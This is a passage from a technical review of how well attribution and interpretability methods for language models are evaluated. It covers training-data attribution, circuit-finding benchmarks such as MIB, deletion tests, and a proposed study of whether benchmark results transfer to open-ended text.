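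Akyürek and colleagues measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct source always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On the real facts, BM25 scored 0.78 and TracIn, a gradient method, scored at most 0.62. On the invented facts, TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. The two datasets differ in several ways, so the reversal can't be attributed to the wording alone. CATT, by contrast, can add look-alikes without changing the original documents. Akyürek and colleagues also ranked only a limited set of candidates that always included every correct source, while methods in CATT have to rank the whole fine-tuning set.

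Keyword search still does well on FTRACE with newer models. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports results for two models with about a billion parameters. BM25's 50 highest-ranked documents included 78% of the correct sources for one model and 86% for the other, compared with 13% and 9% for EK-FAC.

### Why confident tokens lose their weight

Language models usually train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct next token. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. By the chain rule, the two gradients are

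$$\nabla(-\log p) = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p, \qquad \nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big) = -\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p$$

so the cross-entropy gradient is $1 - p$ times the log-odds gradient. A token that the model predicts with $p = 0.99$ keeps 1% of its log-odds gradient, while one with $p = 0.2$ keeps 80%. In a memorised document about f7, the model may be almost certain of v7. The token that matters most then adds very little to the score, and less predictable words dominate it.

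For one document about a routing rule, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the names of the objects and ranked the document 1,499th out of 1,500. The log-odds gave the highest scores mainly to the words for the correct queue and ranked the document 12th.

In their second change, Yu and colleagues averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document, which also removes the advantage of short documents. The table shows Grad-Dot's recall in one setting, with look-alikes and 50 documents per function.

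| Loss | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

This is among the largest improvements. The two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points for six methods, averaged over the three tasks. On routing rules, however, the best gradient method, EK-FAC, reached a recall of only 0.55. Other small numbers of tokens worked about as well as ten on the function tasks, but the rules needed more tokens. Users can't tune this number the same way on a real model, because they don't know the correct answer.

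The log-odds version also departs from Koh and Liang's formula by removing the factor $1 - p$, and the case for doing so rests on results rather than on the derivation. The factor belongs in an estimate of what a small change would do now, because the model was trained on cross-entropy and a document it already predicts perfectly contributes no gradient at the final weights. But the factor can hide what the document taught the model earlier in training, much as a plain gradient misses a saturated input.

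### Removing the documents and retraining

A method that finds the documents containing a fact may still miss the ones that made the model learn it. Park and colleagues compared BM25 and TRAK on both tasks using FTRACE-TREX. BM25 was much better at finding the annotated sources, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.77 compared with TRAK's 0.42. But when they removed each method's highest-ranked documents and retrained the model, accuracy on the chosen facts fell by 34% with TRAK's selection and by only 10% with BM25's. Removing the annotated sources lowered it by 12%.

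The model may learn from sentence patterns. For example, "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" could help it answer that a person from Korea is Korean. The model's original training data also included Wikipedia, so it may have partly learned many of the facts before fine-tuning. Using invented facts rules out this earlier learning.

Yu and colleagues used the same dataset to check their changes outside CATT. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, and chose 50 facts that it had learned. For each method, they removed the highest-ranked training examples for each fact, 11,522 of the 1.56 million in total, and retrained the model with eight random seeds. The table shows the fall in accuracy on the 50 facts in percentage points, so higher numbers are better.

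| Method | Original score | Log-odds | Log-odds, top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | not possible |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Grad-Dot | 7 | 22 | 23 |

Removing BM25's selection cost 15 points, although it contained 76% of the annotated sources. Removing all of the annotated sources cost 9.

TRAK improved by a factor of 4.9, entirely because of the change of loss, which in its formula means dropping $1 - p_d$. This version of TRAK doesn't score single tokens, so the top-ten rule can't apply to it. For the other two methods, the rule changed the result by at most 6 points in either direction at any of the three removal sizes tested. The outside check therefore supports the log-odds correction but not the selection of tokens.

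The 4.9-fold improvement was also over a weak version of TRAK, which used one model instead of averaging over ten. EK-FAC was much stronger to begin with and improved by a factor of about 1.5. Some of the fall in accuracy reflects wider damage. Removing the examples selected using log-odds lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces, by 8 to 15 points, but hardly changed accuracy on facts with different relations. The removed examples probably include some that taught the model how to answer a type of question.

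None of this shows how well the correction works on pretraining data. Sindlinger and colleagues used the standard loss to trace the Wikipedia facts that their model had lost. At most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both entities in the fact, and with a method closely related to EK-FAC, 66% mentioned only one. CATT's queries also have one-token answers, whereas open-ended text has no tractable ground truth, according to *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026).

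## Do results in known settings predict reliability on open-ended language models?

In most of the tests so far, the model picks a class or a single word, or answers yes or no, but people mostly use language models to write whole emails, reports and programs. Test results could support three claims about that kind of use: that a method which fails the test will also fail in use, that a method which passes will work, and that the better of two methods in the test will still be better in use. Any of these can hold without the others. For example, if two methods score 0.9 and 0.7 in a test, but 0.5 and 0.3 on a real model where chance is 0.3, their ranking has carried over even though both do much worse and the second is no better than chance.

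### When a failure carries over

Several benchmarks rest on the argument that the test is easier than real use, so a method that fails it can't be expected to work in harder settings. Zhong and colleagues make this argument for Pando, as do Yang and Kim for their pasted-object test and Gupta and colleagues for InterpBench.

The argument implicitly assumes that no aspect of the test is harder for the method than real use would be. InterpBench, for example, has simple tasks and tiny models, but its training seems to leave those models with very small gradients. If ordinary language models have larger gradients, a gradient method could fail on InterpBench and still work on them.

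There is some indirect evidence for this. The mechanistic interpretability benchmark *MIB* includes a model with a known circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), trained much like InterpBench's. On that model, plain attribution patching had an AUROC of 0.73, about the same as one version with integrated gradients (0.71) and below another (0.81). In InterpBench it was clearly the worst method. One difference is that *MIB* takes gradients of the gap between two answers' scores, which, unlike cross-entropy gradients, don't shrink when a model is confident. This fits Gupta and colleagues' suspicion, although one model isn't enough to confirm it.

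Whether a method's failure in a known setting carries over to a language model depends on its cause. Leave-one-out misses both inputs of an OR because it removes only one input at a time, so it fails in the same way on every model with redundant evidence. A failure caused by small gradients carries over only to models with small gradients, and researchers can measure the gradients in the target model. A failure from any cause refutes the claim that a method works on all transformers.

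### When a success carries over

In the planted-word tests, the best methods for BERT were among the worst for an LSTM, which was an early warning that success on one model may not carry over to another. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) allows a comparison with natural text. It uses 29,000 examples from real sentences in which a model has to choose between two forms of a verb, such as "smile" and "smiles" after "The officers that love the skater". The correct explanation is the verb's subject, here "officers".

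The comparison covered three methods that divide the output score among the input tokens. The first is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with attention weights treated as constants. The second, AttnLRP, also passes relevance back through the attention weights. The third, ALTI-Logit, follows contributions back through the attention layers but stops at the MLP blocks. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scored tokens belonged to the subject.

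| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Gradient norm | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The BERT column agrees with the results from known settings. Gradient norms found planted words in BERT almost every time and gradient times input did badly, and the same is true here on natural sentences. On Llama, however, the gradient norm is barely better than random. Ye and colleagues' puzzles would not have predicted this, because the gradient norm was usually the best gradient method there on earlier Llama models. The leading method also changes from GPT-2 to Llama, but within each family it is the same in the larger model that Arras and colleagues tested. They don't know why the families differ.

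The answer key is an assumption about which words the models use. In the example sentence, "love" is also a plural verb, so a model could use it instead of "officers" to determine that "smile" should be plural. A method that correctly reported this would receive a lower score.

An attribution method's success therefore seems to carry over better from planted to natural text within one model family than from one family to another. This pattern comes from two studies of short answers, neither of which was designed to test it.

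### Whether the ranking carries over

*MIB* is the closest thing to a direct test of rankings, because it scores the same circuit-finding methods on a model with a known circuit and on four ordinary language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The model with the known circuit does only IOI. The tasks for the ordinary models are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset, but only Llama has results for all of them.

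For the known circuit, *MIB* reports AUROC over edges. The ordinary models have no answer key, so it keeps only the highest-scored edges, replaces the activations on all others with those from a second prompt, and measures how much of the original behaviour survives:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and for the answer to the second prompt. $N$ is the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $\varnothing$ the model with every edge replaced. If the gap is 4 for the full model, 2 for the circuit and −4 with every edge replaced, $f$ is 6/8, or 0.75.

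*MIB* repeats this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the average of $f$, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the average of $|1 - f|$, and zero is best. The two measures can rank methods differently. Suppose one method's circuits have $f = 0.75$ at every size and another's have $f = 2$, because they leave out parts of the model that work against the right answer. The second method has a better performance ratio (2 compared with 0.75) but a worse distance (1 compared with 0.25).

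The table shows AUROC for the known circuit, and distance for two ordinary models, all on IOI. "Mean" and "optimised" refer to the values that replace an activation. The other patching methods use values from the second prompt.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
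| Attribution patching, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, optimised | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching of nodes, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
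| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

*MIB* doesn't report rank correlations, but its scores are enough to calculate them. Across the ten methods, the Spearman correlation between scores on the known circuit and scores on GPT-2 is −0.03. It is 0.65 between the known circuit and Qwen, and 0.47 between GPT-2 and Qwen.

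Exact patching has a large effect on these correlations. It ranks last on the known circuit, below random, but first on GPT-2, so failures don't always carry over. *MIB* ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, so its scores may be less reliable. Without it, the correlations are 0.35, 0.58 and 0.89, and results on the two ordinary models correlate much more strongly with each other than with results on the known circuit.

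That could be because the known circuit is unrealistic, or because its scores measure something other than distance. Distance is measured by ablation, and it favours methods that make the same replacements as the test. Attribution patching with mean values scored slightly higher than the standard version on the known circuit (0.78 against 0.73) but did far worse on GPT-2 (a distance of 0.29 against 0.03). *MIB* explains that circuits found with values from the second prompt do better partly because the evaluation uses those values too. Measuring distance on the known-circuit model as well would show how much of the disagreement comes from using different measures.

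### How little a few methods can show

Suppose a study compares five methods in two settings and finds the same order except that two neighbours have swapped places. Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. This looks like strong agreement. But of the 120 possible orders of five methods, five match a given order at least this well: the order itself and the four with one swap of neighbours. Another five are equally close to its reverse. The two-sided p-value is therefore 10/120, or 0.08. With four methods, even a perfect match gives 2/24, which is also 0.08.

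With ten methods, a correlation must be about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlation between results on the known circuit and on Qwen just reaches this when exact patching is included. Even then, it overstates the evidence, because seven of the ten methods are versions of attribution patching and so aren't independent.

A user may care more about which method ranks first than about the whole ranking. Integrated gradients over activations was best on the known circuit. Its distance was also the lowest, or within 0.04 of the lowest, in nine of the 11 combinations of ordinary model and task in *MIB*. In the other two, where Llama answered science questions, its distances were 0.30 and 0.37, compared with 0.11 and 0.18 for the best method. Choosing the top method from the known circuit would therefore usually have worked well, but choosing the runner-up, attribution patching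 with mean values, would have worked badly on GPT-2 and Gemma.

The rankings are also unstable among ordinary models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods, using *MIB*'s tasks and measures with a hidden test set. One method, which scores whole paths from input to output, tied for the best distance on the IOI task with GPT-2, at 0.02, but had a distance of 0.57 with Qwen, not far from the 0.72 of a random circuit. A method that discards edges whose effect changes sign between samples did especially well on distance, while an average of four existing methods did best on the performance ratio. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner and conclude that the best method seems to depend on the measure. They list no known-circuit scores for the entries, so the competition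 doesn't show whether results transfer from known settings.

### Why open-ended text has no answer key

All of these tasks have one right answer, usually a single token. Suppose instead that a hotel guest writes that she will arrive late with a baby and needs a cot, and a language model drafts a 120-word reply. Another run might produce a different reply that is just as good. It isn't obvious whether an attribution method should explain the exact words, the offer of a quiet room or the friendly tone, and each could have a different correct attribution.

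There are also 120 words to explain, and most of them depend on the words before them. The evidence is redundant too, because "baby" and "cot" each suggest a family room. This is the OR problem again, but here there is no designer who knows which words the model needed.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, call the interpretation of generative models fundamentally ill-posed. They narrow the task by using sentences of the prompt to explain chosen sentences of the response, but this doesn't establish which prompt sentences are the correct explanation.

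A common shortcut is to attribute each generated token to the prompt and add up the scores. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that this misses any influence that passes through text the model has already written. Suppose the last word of an answer gets 0.2 of its attribution from clue A in the prompt and 0.8 from a step the model wrote earlier, and that step got 0.1 of its attribution from clue A and 0.9 from clue B. Counting only direct influence gives clue A a score of 0.2 and clue B a score of 0. Including the influence that passes through the written step raises clue A to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 and clue B to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which reverses their order.

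For all tokens together, this calculation is

$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where row $i$ of $A$ holds the direct influence of every earlier token on token $i$, and $Y$ holds the total influence over all paths. Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero and make each token's incoming scores add up to 1, because negative values make the totals unstable. A word that argued against the answer therefore disappears from the explanation. They report an average gain in faithfulness of up to 40% over simple addition. The approach addresses the problem in Ye and colleagues' test with written reasoning, where the steps took most of the attribution, but it depends on the direct scores being right in the first place.

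### Deletion tests

When the correct explanation is unknown, researchers usually use deletion tests, which remove the highest-ranked words and measure how much the output changes. Another test keeps only those words, which should leave the output nearly the same if the attribution is good. The usual doubt about ablation applies here. So does the OR problem, because removing "baby" may not change the output while "cot" is still there.

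Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the result depends on the way words are removed. They kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with passages from other texts in the dataset. Their score is the share of the prediction that survives:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

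In one example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a probability of 0.78. The probability is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, and 0.50 for an empty input. The two words therefore preserve 0.22 of the 0.28 increase over the empty input, a score of 0.79. This is higher than the scores of 46 out of 50 random selections of the same number of tokens, altered in the same way, which gives a win rate of 92%. When replacement text fills the gaps, the win rate for the same two words is only 44%.

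The comparison with random tokens improves on older deletion tests because both of the inputs being compared are damaged. It also shows when an attribution does worse than random selection. When tokens were deleted, 18 of 56 combinations of model, English dataset and method had a win rate below 50%.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the cases they highlight, win rates differed by 8 to 44 percentage points depending on whether text was deleted or replaced. The largest gap was for attention weights in Llama 3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For gradients on the same task, it was 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with replacement. Attention therefore looks slightly better than gradients with deletion and far worse with replacement.

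Gaps of this size are unusual. Across 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset, the median gap for attention was 1.7 points. On long film reviews, replacement rather than deletion gave most models the higher win rate, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review does more damage than deleting 80% of a sentence. But a user who runs only one test can't tell whether their case is one of the exceptions. Basu and Chakraborty recommend running both tests and trusting the result when they agree.

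Their evidence for this advice includes four cases in which gradients picked words such as "a" instead of "gorgeous" and both tests gave a win rate of zero. They treat these attributions as known to be wrong, but that judgement rests partly on plausibility. A model can rely on strange words, as the newsgroup classifier did with "Posting".

How the methods compare also depends on the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on the same sentence-pair task, attention beat gradients by 71.5 points with one prompt and lost by 2.7 with another. GPT-2 was right only 31% and 34% of the time with these prompts, about as often as if it had guessed among the three answers, so the methods were being tested on what were effectively guesses.

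### Keeping the amount of text equal

Some deletion tests use each word's score as the probability of keeping it, instead of selecting a fixed share of top words. A word with a score of 0.8, for example, has an 80% chance of staying in. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favors methods that give high scores to everything, because high scores keep more of the text and the output changes less.

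On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, Grad-ELLM 62, integrated gradients 18, and a method called value zeroing 8. In the version of the test that keeps important words, random scores got 0.132 and integrated gradients 0.089. Random scores did better than every method in the comparison except Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan had designed.

Their remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a target $\pi$:

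$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 keep an average of one word out of four. With $\alpha = ½$, the scores become 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and keep an average of 1.8 words. The words stay in the same order, and every method now keeps the same number of words on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and average the results.

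With this correction, random scores came last on average in the test that keeps important words. Results were less reassuring in the test that removes them. When Mistral 7B wrote biographies, one of the two open-ended tasks, for five of the eight attribution methods, removing the words ranked as important changed the text less than removing random words did. Either those methods or the test is poor, but we can't tell which without knowing the correct explanations.

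Grad-ELLM had the best average in the removal test on both models. On Llama 3.1 8B, this lead depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, whose scores are several times larger than those of the other datasets. Without it, Grad-ELLM would come fourth of eight. Huang and Chan acknowledge that blanking out words still produces inputs unlike natural text.

### Explaining real mistakes

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied attribution to mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four standard benchmarks. The researchers looked for the first wrong token and a better alternative, then used AttnLRP to explain why the model preferred the wrong one. In one case, a user asks for a travel plan in the style of Shakespeare without any commas. The model writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where " and" would have been acceptable. Attribution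 should then show which parts of the text favoured the comma over " and".

One method reduces an open-ended failure to a choice between two tokens, but most failures don't fit. Four language models proposed which token was the first wrong one, and people checked the proposals that at least two of them agreed on. For a failure to qualify, the alternative token had to lead the model being studied to a correct answer, and that model had to have preferred the wrong token by a clear margin.

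| Benchmark | Skill | Average input, tokens | Failures | With a usable pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

That leaves about 200 of 926 failures. The excluded failures probably include many of the hardest to explain, such as answers that go wrong gradually or have no single fix.

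In most of the usable cases outside mathematics, Tan and colleagues found a cause in the scores for the input, usually that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. In the Shakespeare case, the word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against writing a comma. It did in the 4-billion-parameter model, but not in the 0.6-billion-parameter model that made the mistake. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the layers. For example, one model wrote that $1.0175^{20}$ is about 1.40 instead of 1.41, and no word in the prompt accounts for the wrong digit.

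Two of the researchers judged by eye whether the scores explained a failure, so these results mostly concern plausibility. Better evidence of faithfulness comes from another deletion test, in which masking about two of the highest-scored tokens was enough, on average, to turn the model away from the wrong token.

Tan and colleagues also found that larger models corrected most of the small model's mistakes on IFEval and that the larger models' attribution scores shifted against the wrong token. They take this shift as evidence that the improvement is genuine. However, part of the shift is arithmetic, because AttnLRP approximately divides the gap between the two tokens among the inputs, so the scores have to move when the gap moves towards the right token. Tan and colleagues chose the examples because the small model had got them wrong, so almost any other model would do better on them.

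### Retraining as a substitute for an answer key

Training-data attribution has an advantage here because researchers can test it on any kind of output by removing the documents a method selects and retraining the model. Yu and colleagues' log-odds correction passed such a test on real facts, though the outputs were short answers. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* extends the approach to open-ended text.

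The method, DABGO, reverses the usual approach by measuring how learning the generated text changes the model's loss on training documents. It makes two copies of the model and updates each in ten small steps, making the generated text more likely under one copy and less likely under the other. A training passage's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. This assumes that influence is roughly mutual, so a passage that the generated text affects strongly also had a strong effect on the text.

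The researchers trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch, one on Wikipedia and the other on literary works from Project Gutenberg. In their main test, they took one training step on the passages a method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. Training on 20 literary passages changed the probability by 471% when DABGO chose them, 104% when the keyword search BM25 chose them and 43% when they were chosen at random. The test favors DABGO because it resembles DABGO's own procedure. It also counts a fall in probability as a success.

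Retraining the model without the highest-ranked passages is a fairer test. For four generated texts in the style of particular authors, the researchers removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages, at most 0.6% of the training data, and trained a new model each time. Removing the passages chosen by DABGO made the texts harder for the new model to predict than removing those chosen by BM25, a gradient method or a search by similarity of meaning.

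This is evidence that an attribution method can work on open-ended text, but it comes from four texts and a tiny model. Repeating the study on a current language model would take full training runs that almost nobody can afford. The study doesn't measure transfer either, because none of the methods it compares has results from the same model on a benchmark with invented facts.

### A study that would measure transfer

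The evidence so far comes from studies that change the model, the task and the measure at once. A direct test would change the model and the task one at a time and use the same measures throughout.

Researchers could take ten open-weight models from several families and a dozen attribution methods, with all settings fixed in advance. They would train a copy of each model to follow a planted rule in long answers, for example to recommend a lawyer whenever a letter mentions a deposit. They would also find behaviours that the original models had learned on their own, such as writing more formally to someone who mentions a job title. Each model would then face three tasks:

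1. a planted rule with a one-word answer,
2. a planted rule with a long answer,
3. a natural behaviour with a long answer.

If a method does well on the first task but not on the second, length is the problem. If it fails only on the third, the planted rule did not represent natural behaviour well.

The third task needs a substitute for the answer key. The researchers could write pairs of fluent prompts that differ in one sentence, sample 50 replies to each, and count how many show the behaviour. If 80% of replies are formal with the job title and 10% without it, the sentence has an estimated effect of 70 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7. Editing two sentences at once would also show where they provide redundant evidence. Erasure is very similar to these edits, so it should serve as a reference rather than as one of the methods being compared.

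Researchers should also run the same edits on the planted tasks, where the answer is known. If the edits don't recover the planted sentence, they can't be trusted on natural behaviour. If they do, every method has two scores on the planted tasks, one from the answer key and one from the edits. Researchers can then separate the effect of changing the setting from the effect of changing the measure, which they can't do with *MIB*'s scores.

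Each of the three claims then has its own number. For failures, it is the share of methods at chance on the planted tasks that are also at chance on natural behaviour. For successes, it is the share of methods above a threshold, chosen in advance, that stay above it. For rankings, the correlation needs a ceiling, because noisy scores can't agree perfectly. If repeating the planted test on new prompts gives a correlation of 0.8 with the first run, and repeating the natural one gives 0.6, the highest correlation to expect between them is about

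$$\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.69$$

A result of 0.6 would then be close to full agreement. The researchers should also report how much worse a user's results would be if they chose the method that scored best on the planted test instead of the best method for the natural behaviour.

Researchers should estimate uncertainty by resampling models, since a thousand prompts to one model provide little information about another. They should also hold back at least one whole model family until the end, because present evidence suggests that rankings are most likely to change on a new family.
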